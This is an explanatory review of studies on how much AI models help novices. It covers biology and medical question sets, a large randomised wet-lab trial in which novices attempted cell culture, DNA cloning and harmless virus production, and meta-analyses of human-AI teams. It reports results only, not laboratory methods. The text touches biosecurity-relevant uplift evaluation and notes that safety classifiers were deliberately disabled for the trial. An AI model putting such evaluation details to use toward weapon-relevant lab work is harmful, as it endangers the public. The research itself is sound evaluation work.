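| Task set | Novices with models | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25% | 49% |
| LAB-Bench (practical biology research) | 42% | 61% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41% | 41% (average) |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard academic questions) | 28% | 11% (average), 21% (best) |

Humanity's Last Exam is the clearest exception. Zhang and colleagues suggest that going back and forth with a model helps most on open-ended questions. Simpler explanations are that the novices could search the web and compare several models, and that a few found exam questions posted online, which led the researchers to stop collecting data for the exam early. Current models score far higher on it than those in the study, so novices may no longer raise the score.

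The gap on the other tests is harder to explain than the one in the Oxford trial, because participants had each question in writing and could have given it to a model in full. About 81% of those with models asked for direct answers to key questions. But 83% tried to check what the models produced, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. This is only a correlation, but it is consistent with novices sometimes replacing a correct answer with a wrong one because they can't recognise the correct one.

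The study's design limits how far these results apply. Results for most of the question sets come from the same ten people, so despite the many answers, the data give little information about how much novices differ. These ten alternated between conditions in a fixed order, not a random one. The group was labelled "non-STEM" but included a computer science student and someone studying neuroscience and behaviour. Some participants had tested language models or written prompts professionally or in earlier studies, which makes them more skilled users than most novices. All participants knew whether they had a model, so their expectations could have affected their effort.

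### Why the two trials point in opposite directions

Uplift can vary independently of how far people using a model score below the model alone. In the Oxford trial, the models scored 95%, people with a model at most 34.5%, and the comparison group 47%. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, the corresponding scores were 41%, 41% and 10%. The Oxford models were far more accurate on their task, yet uplift was negative because people using them included less of the models' knowledge in their final answers than people could find without them.

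Much of the difference probably comes from how well the comparison groups did without a model. The Oxford scenarios described common conditions, and the comparison group could look them up on a reliable website written for patients. The biology questions were hard enough that novices with a search engine got about 95% of them wrong, which left far more room for a model to help.

A randomised trial with 68 medical students, *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, fits this explanation. Students with a language model put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for students without one. The difference was largest for a case of granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, which 85% of students with a model and none of those without one got right. Medical students know which findings to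 mention and can judge whether a suggested diagnosis fits, so their training may also have contributed.

The trials also differed in what users had to supply. Oxford participants had to write a message from a page of personal details, in which the researchers had deliberately included irrelevant facts, while biology participants could copy the question. The biology participants also had more time for each task, hourly pay and several models to compare, and some had experience with prompting. Their models were about a year newer, and some were trained to reason at length before answering.

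Because all of these things changed at once, the two trials cannot show how much each contributed. A new trial could isolate one of them by giving half of the Oxford participants a button that sends the full scenario to the model. If their scores rose close to the model's own, the loss would come mainly from what users tell the model, whereas little change would mean it came mainly from what they take from its answers.

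### What many experiments show about human-AI teams

People using a model also often score below the model alone in fields outside medicine and biology. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences with Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two average scores by the spread of the scores and corrects for small samples. Human-AI teams did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever scored higher (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

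The result depended strongly on which partner was better. Where people outperformed the AI, teams beat both (g = 0.46). Where the AI outperformed people, teams fell short of it (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, participants did different tasks with the same interface and an equally accurate AI:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
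| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. People's own accuracy also affects how often overruling the AI helps. If the person and the AI make their mistakes independently, the AI is right and the person wrong in 33% of cases with hotel reviews (0.73 × 0.45), while the reverse is true in only 15% (0.27 × 0.55). A person who overrules the AI therefore has more than twice as many chances to spoil a right answer as to correct a wrong one. With birds, the corresponding figures are 14% and 22%, so even someone who overruled the AI at every disagreement would do better than the AI alone. To reach 90%, though, people also had to recognise many of the cases in which the AI was right.

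People can also lose accuracy by misreading agreement. WebWire's *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* (2026) describes an MIT study that found that an AI's advice can harm a decision when the person doesn't realise the advice only repeats what they already know. For example, a radiologist and an AI may both react to the same shadow on a scan, and the radiologist may take the AI's agreement as independent confirmation.

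Most of the experiments in the 2024 analysis involved choosing between fixed options, often with older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI and found the same pattern in an almost entirely different set of studies. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, teams beat people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results that included the AI's own score, teams again did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35, 95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). AI agents searched for papers, selected them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each step. Errors by the agents are less likely to have produced the result because it agrees with the earlier analysis, which people carried out by hand.

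People recruited through online work platforms gained less from AI than other participants did. The Oxford trial recruited through such a platform, so the same models might have helped a more committed group somewhat more.

Comparing people who use a model with whichever scores higher alone, the person or the AI, sets a demanding standard, because researchers identify the better one only after seeing both scores. Someone who has to assign a task beforehand may not know which will do better. For a human uplift study, comparison with people alone remains the right measure of what the model adds. Comparison with the better of the two shows how much higher the score could have been if that one had worked alone.

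### Can users learn to close the gap?

*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) argues that the 2024 analysis was too pessimistic because most experiments gave people no opportunity to learn. It re-examines all 74 papers behind that analysis. A typical study had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were correct. Only ten of the 74 gave such feedback, and none randomly varied whether participants received it. The reanalysis has since appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*.

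| Type of study | Team compared with the better partner (g) | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| AI explains its advice, no feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| AI explains its advice, feedback | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

A credible interval is the range that very probably contains the true value, given the data and the statistical model. Both estimates for studies with feedback are positive, but their intervals include zero, and the last row is based on only 24 results. Studies with feedback may also have had other differences, such as easier tasks or more motivated participants. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that vary feedback directly. The clearest finding is that explanations without feedback were associated with worse teamwork, perhaps because a persuasive explanation makes wrong advice harder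 to reject when people never find out that it was wrong.

In three studies with detailed data, participants gradually learned to follow an AI that was better than they were, but only when the task gave them useful signals. Oxford participants had no comparable chance to learn, because they saw at most two scenarios. Patients outside a trial often don't get one either, because they may never learn what was wrong with them. By contrast, someone writing code finds out within seconds whether it runs. Asking a chatbot is no substitute for such feedback. Its answers can be wrong, as Stefan Herzog, who co-led the reanalysis, points out in Max Planck Neuroscience's *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams* (2026).

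Whether users will eventually reach the model-alone score depends on why they score below it. On multiple-choice biology questions, submitting the model's answer unchanged takes little skill, and novices may do it more often as they come to trust the models. An evaluator who wants to know what such users could soon achieve should give the model-alone score more weight than the score of first-time users.

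However, people who accept every answer can no longer catch the model's mistakes, so a team like the one that identified 90% of the birds would drop to the AI's 73%. Habitual use may also weaken what people contribute. Liu and colleagues found that people gave up more easily after losing access to AI, and suggest that AI conditions people to expect immediate answers.

A model's score of 95% on prepared medical cases is a poor estimate of how well patients using it will do with practice, because patients have to supply facts that the model cannot look up. Practice may not teach them which symptoms matter, and many will consult the model about a given illness only once. This part of the gap is likely to last unless the model learns to ask the right questions.

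## What did the largest laboratory trial with novices find?

Most participants in the studies above gave written answers or wrote code, which a model can often do alone. But a model cannot do hands-on laboratory work such as pipetting, so there is no model-alone score for it, and evaluators have had to guess from written tests how much a model would help someone in the laboratory.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that measured this directly. Active Site, a research non-profit, ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from late June to late August 2025. Earlier hands-on studies were small, short or both. In one pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no laboratory experience tried a basic genetic engineering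 task using either a reasoning model or only the internet.

### Eight weeks at the bench

The 153 participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. About 81% were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects. They could attend 39 four-hour sessions, 156 hours in all. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, including two that came out during the trial. The other 76, the comparison group, had only the internet. The researchers arranged for the models' safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) to be switched off, which removed one reason a model might fail to help.

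Everyone took the same four-hour course in using language models before the random assignment, so the two groups differed only in access, unlike those in the trial with business consultants.

The trial had five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid accurately, keeping human cells alive (cell culture), assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), producing a harmless virus, and measuring an amount of RNA. The researchers treated cell culture, cloning and virus production as the core of the work needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to find a method, work out which equipment they needed and pick materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked.

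Participants knew which group they were in, but the people who judged their work did not. Two couriers collected the samples under coded names and mixed those from the two groups before assessment. Firewalls blocked the comparison group's access to chatbots and to AI summaries in search engines. Four of its members later admitted using AI at least once, but excluding them changed none of the conclusions.

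### Pass or fail

Before the trial, the researchers registered one primary outcome, the share of people who completed all three core tasks. Five people in the comparison group and four in the model group completed all three. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for the separate tasks.

| Task | Comparison group | Model group | Difference in points (95% confidence interval) | p |
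|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) | 0.759 |
| Measuring liquids | 78% | 82% | 4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) | 0.329 |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) | 0.059 |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) | 0.752 |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% | 6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) | 0.192 |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) | 0.290 |

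The p-values come from a one-sided test, which checks only for better performance in the model group. A two-sided test, which also checks for worse performance, would roughly double the cell culture p-value of 0.059.

Twenty-five people left early or missed too many sessions, and the main analysis counts them as failures. Among the 128 who attended regularly, 79.7% of the model group and 62.5% of the comparison group succeeded at cell culture (p = 0.025). Dropping people after random assignment can make two groups less alike, but each group lost about the same number, 13 and 12. The researchers also did not correct for the number of comparisons, which is a bigger concern because cell culture was the only one of several tasks with a significant result. A Bonferroni correction for the four secondary outcomes would have required a p-value below 0.0125. Other measures of cell culture also favored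 the model group, which succeeded about six days earlier on average and whose median successful participant needed three attempts instead of four.

The results for virus production are harder to interpret because participants had to keep cells alive before they could start. Part of the model group's lead in virus production may carry over from cell culture.

Because so few people succeeded at the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which they chose after the trial. The model allows for differences in skill between participants and pulls the estimate for each task towards the average across tasks. For a "typical" task, it estimates that access to the AI models multiplied the success rate by 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the true effect is positive.

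For the three core tasks together, the observed risk ratio was 0.79, but the Bayesian model gives 1.32. The estimate changed direction because the calculation borrows information from tasks on which the model group did better, above all cell culture. Borrowing is reasonable if a chatbot has a similar effect across the tasks, but less so if the chatbot helps people grow cells and misleads them about DNA. Five tasks also give limited evidence about a typical task. The pooled estimate is good evidence against a very large average effect, but weak evidence that the average effect is positive.

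### Progress step by step

Under pass/fail scoring, someone who never started a task gets the same score as someone who failed the final check, so Hong and colleagues also recorded how far each person got. They divided the four tasks after the first into 22 steps, from reporting a start to meeting the criterion for success. At 21 of the 22 steps, the share of participants who got that far was larger in the model group. A regression on the furthest step each participant reached put the probability that the model group made more progress at 81% to 96%, depending on the task.

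The lead on 21 of 22 steps is weaker evidence than it looks, because the steps are not independent. If they were independent coin tosses, a lead on at least 21 would happen by chance about once in 180,000 trials. But nobody can reach the fifth step of a task without passing the first four. If ten more people in one group start a task, and people in both groups then drop out at the same rate, that group will lead at every later step. The 22 steps are therefore closer to four comparisons, one per task, and even these involve the same people. The regression accounts for the dependence between steps within each task, so its probabilities are a better guide to the strength of the evidence.

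The steps also measure different things. Reporting a start or requesting materials, right or wrong, shows activity more than skill. In the cloning task, the model group made its first requests sooner, but the two groups requested the correct materials at similar rates, according to the researchers' coding.

At the end of the cloning task, participants had to assemble two DNA constructs, and the two kinds of score ranked the groups differently. In the model group, 22 people reached the researchers' intermediate milestone by getting at least one construct right or nearly right, compared with 18 in the comparison group. But only 12 people in the model group got both constructs entirely right, compared with 14 in the comparison group. Differences this small could easily be chance, and they are not evidence that the models helped people reach the milestone and then held them back.

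A score by steps also depends on where the researchers set the thresholds. In virus production, 14 people in the model group met the criterion for success, but only 10 reached the milestone that was supposed to come before it. After the trial, but before they knew who was in which group, the researchers lowered the final threshold to a fifth of its original value because they had given participants too little material to reach it. They left the milestone unchanged, which is probably why it was harder to reach than the final threshold. Their later analysis by steps used an easier intermediate criterion instead.

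Which score to use depends on the question. The pass/fail result shows whether novices could complete the whole sequence, which matters because half a construct is of no use. For an early sign that models are starting to help, the scores for individual steps are more useful, since an effect can show up there before anyone finishes. Hong and colleagues suggest that people who get further might eventually succeed with more time. That is plausible for participants who were still improving when the trial ended, but more time would not help those who were repeating a method that could not work.

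### Where the statistical power went

The researchers simulated the trial to choose its size, using their own estimates of how often people would succeed. They assumed that 18.8% of the comparison group and 40.4% of the model group would complete all three core tasks. With about 75 people in each group, a trial would detect a difference that large 90% of the time.

| Task | Comparison group, assumed | Comparison group, observed | Uplift, assumed | Uplift, observed |
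|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 55% | 5 points | 14 points |
| Molecular cloning | 58.5% | 18% | 27 points | −3 points |
| Virus production | 42% | 12% | 21 points | 6 points |
| All three | 18.8% | 6.6% | 21.6 points | −1.4 points |

They predicted almost exactly how many people would manage cell culture without a model, but were far too optimistic about the other two tasks. They also expected the models to help most with cloning and least with cell culture, but the observed difference was largest for cell culture and smallest for cloning.

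Low success rates reduce statistical power because almost everyone gets the same result. When researchers compare odds, each participant contributes information roughly in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. This is 0.25 when half of the people succeed and about 0.062 when 6.6% do. On the primary outcome, the 76 people in the comparison group provided about as much information as 19 people would on a task that half of them could do. Active Site points out that one or two lucky participants could change the result. If two more people in the model group had completed the core tasks, its success rate would have been 7.8%, above the comparison group's.

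Hong and colleagues calculated afterwards that, given the success rate observed in the comparison group, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2 and a 73% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 3. An odds ratio of 2 would have raised the share of people who completed the core tasks from 6.6% to about 12%, so the trial would probably have missed it if the models had nearly doubled that share.

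The trial still provides a fair amount of information about how many more novices out of a hundred would succeed. The confidence interval for the difference ends at 6.9 points, which rules out anything like the 21.6-point gain that the planners had assumed. The relative effect remains uncertain. Its interval runs from about a quarter of the comparison group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate, so it is largely unclear whether a rare success became twice as common.

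Like the planners, other people expected too many novices to succeed. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report forecasts that the Forecasting Research Institute collected from 77 people before the results were known. The median forecast was that 12% would complete the core tasks without a model and 27% with one. Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, came closest with 8% and 16%. The 17 virologists were furthest off, with 30% and 40%, perhaps because people who do this work every day forget how hard it was to learn. With so few virologists, the difference between the groups is uncertain. A larger pilot with novices would have been a better basis for choosing the sample size than expert opinion.

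### How participants used the models

People in the model group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, or about one every ten minutes. Individual use over the whole trial ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes).

About 40% never uploaded an image, although a photograph of cells or equipment might help a model work out what had gone wrong. METR's note on the trial gives this as a possible example of people being slow to learn what the models can do, but adds that more data would be needed to know whether images help. The 40% figure may be too high, because the researchers could count uploads only for the OpenAI and Google models, and anyone who sent images only to Claude would be counted as having sent none.

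Heavier use did not predict success at cell culture, the only task with enough successes for the researchers to check. For each standard deviation of extra use, the odds of success were 1.39 times as high (95% confidence interval 0.71 to 2.73). For image uploads, the ratio was 0.95 (0.59 to 1.52). Hong and colleagues take this as evidence that more use does not simply bring more success. This evidence is weak because the first interval includes both a moderate disadvantage and a large benefit. The comparison is also not randomised, and people who are stuck tend to ask more questions, which could hide a real benefit from asking.

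Over the eight weeks, participants with access to the models came to think the models helped less than they had first believed, while those without access became more convinced that the models would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Watching someone handle cells probably conveys things that a written description leaves out.

The chat logs suggest that the quality of the help varied with the task. Participants could get usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture. For cloning, they needed the model to analyse DNA sequences and recommend particular fragments and materials, and it often got these wrong.

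### What the notebooks showed

These errors hardly seemed to matter under the original coding. Sixty of the 77 people in the model group requested materials for the cloning task, and the researchers recorded 56 of them as requesting the right ones. Only 12 succeeded at the task. It looked as if most participants had got past the part that a chatbot could help with and then failed at the lab work.

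In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) found that this was misleading. Researchers from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND went through the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. Many of the 56 had requested several DNA fragments, only some of which were right. The team therefore recoded each person by the fragments they had used in their last attempt.

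| Outcome for the 60 people who requested materials | Original coding | Recoding |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong fragments | 4 | 27 |
| Right fragments, wrong assembly method | not separated | 4 |
| Workable plan, but failed later | 44 | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |

The new coding changed nobody's final result, but it changed the apparent reasons for failure. Under the original coding, 44 of the 48 people who failed had chosen correctly and then failed in the laboratory. Under the new coding, 33 people chose the right fragments, and 29 of them also had a method that could work. Of those 29, 17 failed at a later step. The other 31 people who failed had plans that could not have worked, however skilled they were in the laboratory. Better advice could have prevented these errors, since people can choose fragments and a method entirely on a computer.

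Of the 29 people with a workable plan, 12 succeeded, or 41%. Rodriguez and colleagues say the success rate for the hands-on part could be "as high as" 41%, because nobody knows how the people with a bad plan would have done with a good one. If none of them could have managed the laboratory work even with a good plan, the rate for all 60 would have been 20%. If they were as able as the others, about 25 of the 60 would have succeeded with a good plan, rather than 12. The second assumption is generous, because people who spotted the right fragments, or noticed that a model's suggestion made no sense, may also have been more careful in the laboratory.

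Using the last attempt may also attribute too many failures to planning. Someone could choose the right fragments, spoil the experiment through poor technique, blame the fragments and switch to the wrong ones. The recoding would count that person as a planning failure. Wrong plans also don't always come from wrong advice, since people can misread or ignore a correct answer, though the transcripts show that the models often gave bad advice.

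The recoded figures describe only the model group. They help to explain why that group performed poorly, but uplift also depends on the comparison group, where 14 of 76 people completed the cloning task without a model. To show that bad advice removed the uplift, one would want to know how many people in the comparison group had a workable plan, judged by the same standard. If far fewer did, the models helped with planning and the benefit disappeared later. If the numbers were similar, the models added little even to planning, the part of the task that seemed to suit them best.

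Rodriguez and colleagues also examined models from 2026. They report that these models no longer make several of the serious mistakes the 2025 models made and handle poorly written prompts much better. They therefore expect that future trials could find greater uplift. Better advice is a good reason to expect this, but only a new trial with novices can show how much it improves their laboratory work.

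### Which explanations hold up

The shortage of successes explains why the trial could have missed a doubling on the primary outcome, but it does not explain the cloning result. The planners expected a gain of 27 points on that task, and the confidence interval ends at 9.2. The models helped with cloning much less than expected, and the shortfall needs an explanation other than chance.

Weak models are the best explanation for the cloning result. In the laboratory trial, the models made mistakes with the DNA sequences they were given, and novices could not tell. This does not mean the models lacked general biology knowledge, as some of them greatly improved novices' scores on computer-based biology tasks in a study by Zhang and colleagues. The trial's models may also have produced a worthwhile gain in cell culture, where their advice was mostly usable.

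Weak use of the models is harder to isolate. Rodriguez and colleagues chose the fragment task partly because they expected a model to get it right if the user supplied enough context. On that view, poor prompts caused some of the wrong advice. But whether a prompt is good enough depends on the model that receives it. If a 2026 model correctly answers a vague question that its predecessor got wrong, the user's lack of skill no longer matters, even though the user has learned nothing. An evaluator could separate poor prompting from the 2025 models' limitations by having experts put the same problem to those models. If the experts got correct plans, the novices' prompts would be at fault.

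Hands-on skill is still part of the explanation, but a smaller part than the first coding implied. Seventeen people had a workable plan for cloning and still failed. But more than half of the comparison group succeeded at cell culture with no teacher and no model, although many experts think people have to learn it from a teacher. Cell culture also had the largest observed uplift of any task. A need for manual skill lowers success rates in both groups, but it limits uplift only where a model cannot help people acquire the skill.

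Fixing the advice on cloning alone would not have produced the result the planners expected. Only 14 of the 77 people in the model group completed virus production. At that rate, at most 18% could have completed the three core tasks, even if all 77 had succeeded at cloning. The figure might have been somewhat higher, because people who finished cloning sooner would have had more time for the other tasks. Before the reanalysis appeared, Parry and colleagues surveyed forecasters who had already seen the 2025 results, and the median forecast for a model group in a 2026 repeat was 7%. That forecast would be too low if newer models also help with virus production, but the 2025 trial provides little evidence about whether models help with that task.

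## How do the choice and training of participants change the result?

The laboratory trial's researchers counted all 153 participants as novices, although half had backgrounds in biological subjects. Novices have little or no experience in the field tested and experts have a great deal, but there is no standard for how much experience separates the two. Each research team therefore sets its own limits, which affect how much uplift it finds.

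### Who counts as a novice?

To decide who counts as a novice, some teams set a limit on practical experience, others rely on what people say about their background, and a few use a test. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) gave 179 students, most of them engineering undergraduates, 15 questions on machine learning and counted those with fewer than eight correct answers as novices. They then asked the students to spend three days learning how language models work, either with ChatGPT or with any resources except language models.

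| Study | Rule for novices | Who took part |
|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | At most two weeks of hands-on work in the main laboratory techniques | 153 people from the Boston area, 81% of them undergraduates |
| Zhang and colleagues, written questions | Little or no experience of complex biological experiments, by their own account | Ten people, mostly from subjects such as English, film and psychology |
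| *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* | No laboratory experience in biology | Ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory |
| Anand and Idan | Fewer than 8 of 15 test questions correct | Students, mostly in engineering |

The first rule limits participants' practical experience but not their knowledge, so a student who has passed several biology courses but spent very little time in a laboratory can take part. That knowledge could lower uplift by helping the comparison group find a method online, or raise it by helping the model group ask better questions.

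The ten people in the second study knew little biology, which left a lot of room for a model to help, and some had tested language models before. Both factors probably made uplift higher than it would be for people who knew more biology and had less practice with chatbots.

The Los Alamos rule is the strictest about laboratory experience, but people who work at a national laboratory may be unusually comfortable with technical procedures. Experts also helped participants who got stuck. Within two attempts, three of the five people without a model and four of the five with one completed the task. Because most of the comparison group succeeded, there was little room for uplift, and the researchers concluded that the task was too easy to separate the groups.

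A test avoids relying on people's own accounts of what they know, but any cut-off is somewhat arbitrary. Anand and Idan's rule classifies a student with seven correct answers as a novice and one with eight as an "advanced learner". An engineering student may also fail the test but still know enough mathematics to learn the subject quickly without ChatGPT, which would lower uplift.

Definitions of expertise vary just as much. OpenAI's experts had doctorates and laboratory experience, while an undergraduate could count as an advanced learner in another study after three or four lectures' worth of machine learning. Two studies that compare "novices" with "experts" may reach different results because they compare different people.

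### Why knowledge of the field can raise or lower uplift

Suppose someone answers a question alone, then sees a model's answer and decides which to keep. If the person and the model make their mistakes independently, then

Uplift = (1 − u) × m × a − u × (1 − m) × b

u is the chance that the person is right without the model, and m is the chance that the model is right, given how this person asks. a is the chance that the person switches to the model's answer when they are wrong and the model is right, and b is the chance that they switch when they are right and the model is wrong. The first term counts corrected mistakes, and the second counts right answers changed to wrong ones.

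Experts have a higher u, so they have fewer mistakes to correct. But they also ask better questions, which raises m, and they are better at recognising right and wrong answers, which raises a and lowers b. Either effect can dominate, as these invented numbers show:

| Person and task | u | m | a | b | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice, question supplied in writing | 20% | 80% | 75% | 50% | 46 points |
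| Expert, question supplied in writing | 70% | 80% | 90% | 10% | 20 points |
| Novice, must describe the problem | 10% | 30% | 50% | 50% | 10 points |
| Expert, must describe the problem | 40% | 70% | 90% | 10% | 37 points |

On a task where anyone can paste the question into the chatbot, novices gain more than experienced participants because they start lower. On a task where participants must decide what to tell the model and check its answer, novices start even lower but gain less, because they leave out details the model needs and can't tell whether its answer is right.

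*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) found larger gains among weaker participants on a task closer to the first kind. In late 2025, 1,174 adults in Argentina read an email from a fictional boss, studied several sources of information and wrote a reply that diagnosed a business problem and proposed a solution. A randomly selected group had an assistant based on GPT-4.1. The researchers compared participants who had completed more than half of a degree with those who had less education.

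The assistant raised the scores of the less educated group by 1.24 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread) and those of the more educated group by 0.83, which narrowed the gap between them from 0.55 to 0.14. One possible reason that a gap remained is that, in the chat logs, more educated participants wrote more detailed prompts and organised their work with the assistant somewhat better. The task required no specialist knowledge, so the result is better evidence about the effect of general education than about that of expertise in a field.

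Workplace studies have often found that AI helps less skilled and less experienced workers more. Cruces and colleagues cite a study of 5,172 customer-support agents by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, in which an AI assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15% on average. Novice and lower-skilled agents gained 30 to 34%, while the most experienced gained little.

Stronger participants can also gain more. In the trial with business consultants, competent coders gained more than average from ChatGPT on one task, though less than average on another. In an experiment by Otis and colleagues, cited by Cruces and colleagues, Kenyan entrepreneurs received an AI business assistant. It had no significant effect on average revenue or profit, but entrepreneurs who were already doing well gained and those who were doing badly lost. The Argentine experiment may have had the opposite result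 because everyone in it received the same well-defined problem, whereas an entrepreneur has to decide what to ask about and which advice to act on.

Sometimes people in the middle gain most. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a field experiment in customer service at Alibaba. Access to an AI assistant cut the time agents needed to identify a customer's problem by 6.4% among the weakest fifth of agents, 10.9% among the middle fifth and 3.9% among the strongest fifth. One would expect this pattern if the weakest agents struggle to use the assistant's suggestions and the strongest hardly need them. However, the total length of chats fell most among the weakest agents, by 5.7%, so who gains most also depends on which outcome is measured.

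An effect modifier is a participant characteristic that changes the size of the uplift. A characteristic can predict high scores without being an effect modifier. In the laboratory trial, each extra standard deviation on a test of non-verbal reasoning was associated with 1.91 times the odds of success at cell culture (95% confidence interval 1.24 to 2.94). But this relationship was about equally strong for participants with and without a model, so there was no sign that reasoning ability changed the uplift.

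Hong and colleagues estimated that each extra standard deviation of previous biology experience multiplied the model's odds ratio by 0.68, which would mean that more experienced people gained less. But the interval runs from 0.34 to 1.36, so the data are also compatible with more experienced people gaining more. The researchers found no effect modifiers, but a trial of this size could easily have missed one.

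### AI literacy is a different skill

AI literacy is skill in prompting a model, judging its answers and fitting it into one's work. It can vary independently of field knowledge. If a study compares virologists who rarely use chatbots with professional chatbot testers who know no virology, the groups differ in both AI literacy and field knowledge, so the study can't show which one matters.

Anand and Idan measured students' knowledge separately from their skill with AI. They found that neither grades nor previous knowledge predicted how much students gained from studying with ChatGPT. The gains rose with what they call AI interaction competence, which is close to AI literacy. Students with a lot of it gained much more than average, while those with little gained little or did worse.

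There are three reasons to be careful with this result. Students rated their own competence in a survey before the experiment, and confident students may differ from others in many ways. The students were also studying language models, and the test at the start included questions on the models' common shortcomings and on prompting, so knowing how to use a chatbot was partly knowledge of the field. Finally, the outcome was an exam after the three days, so the study measured what people learned with ChatGPT rather than how well they performed while using it.

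The laboratory trial did not show that experienced chatbot users gain more. Each extra standard deviation of self-reported experience with language models multiplied the odds ratio for cell culture by an estimated 0.57 (0.28 to 1.16), which would mean a smaller gain, but chance could explain this result. Everyone had also taken a four-hour course beforehand, which may have reduced the differences between participants, and self-reports may be a poor measure of how well people use a chatbot.

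### Recruit, train, stratify or adjust?

The practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed described four ways to deal with differences in AI literacy. Each one suits a different question.

| Choice | What the evaluator does | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Recruit for it | Admits only people with a certain level of skill | How much does the model add for users at this level? |
| Train everyone | Gives all participants the same course before random assignment | How much does the model add for people with this much training? |
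| Stratify | Sorts people by skill and randomises within each level | How does uplift differ between skill levels? |
| Adjust afterwards | Includes skill in the statistical analysis | How much does the model add once chance differences in skill between the groups are removed? |

Recruiting skilled users is the most direct way to estimate what a model could add once more people know how to use it, but it may exaggerate what the public can do now. One practitioner at an AI company expected little uplift among people who had never used generative AI, but thought the same people might succeed after six months of learning. Another complained that studies often confuse this kind of future use with use today.

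Training everyone gives participants a common minimum, but it doesn't make them equally skilled. Both groups need the same course, as in the laboratory trial, or the result will combine the effects of access and training.

Stratifying by skill ensures that both groups have similar numbers of people at each level. It also lets evaluators report uplift separately for each level, though each estimate is then based on fewer people. Adjusting the results for skill afterwards is easier because it only requires measuring skill before the trial. Measuring it after the trial would be misleading, because people in the model group have had more practice. Adjustment can make the comparison fairer and more precise, but it can't show how skilled users would perform if hardly any took part.

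### What does training in AI use change?

The best way to find out whether AI literacy affects uplift is to randomise it. Chen and Bao (2026), in *Training for Technology*, did this with 164 law students, who took an exam on spotting the legal issues in a case. One group had no language model, a second could use one if they wished, and a third had the same choice after about ten minutes of training.

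Access to the model did not improve untrained students' results, but trained students scored 0.27 grade points higher than untrained students with access (p = 0.027), about a third of a letter grade. Training also raised the share of students who used the model from 26% to 41%. An evaluator who had tested only untrained students would have reported no uplift, partly because about three quarters of them never used the model.

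Chen and Bao's estimates suggest that training worked mainly by persuading more students to use the model, rather than by helping existing users use it better. But if the whole gain came from the extra 15% of students who used it, each of them would have gained 0.27 / 0.15 = 1.8 grade points, or roughly two letter grades, which is hard to believe. Chance may have inflated the estimate (Chen and Bao acknowledge that their confidence intervals are wide), or training may also have helped in other ways.

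A fourth group, with training but no model, would have shown whether training alone raises scores, since it might make students more motivated or give them ideas about how to approach the exam. With all four groups, an evaluator can calculate uplift separately for trained and untrained people and compare the two to see how much training changes it.

Other studies measure changes in the users themselves. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) randomly assigned some of its American participants to an exercise in which they played a language model in training. This group then rated their own AI literacy at 55.2 on average, compared with 51.4 in the control group, a difference of more than half a standard deviation. However, people can come to feel more skilled without getting better results. In Anand and Idan's experiment, some of the novices with ChatGPT received an outline of the topics to study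 and a suggested order. This guidance reduced the spread of their scores, which suggests that help with the subject can partly make up for differences in how well people use a chatbot.

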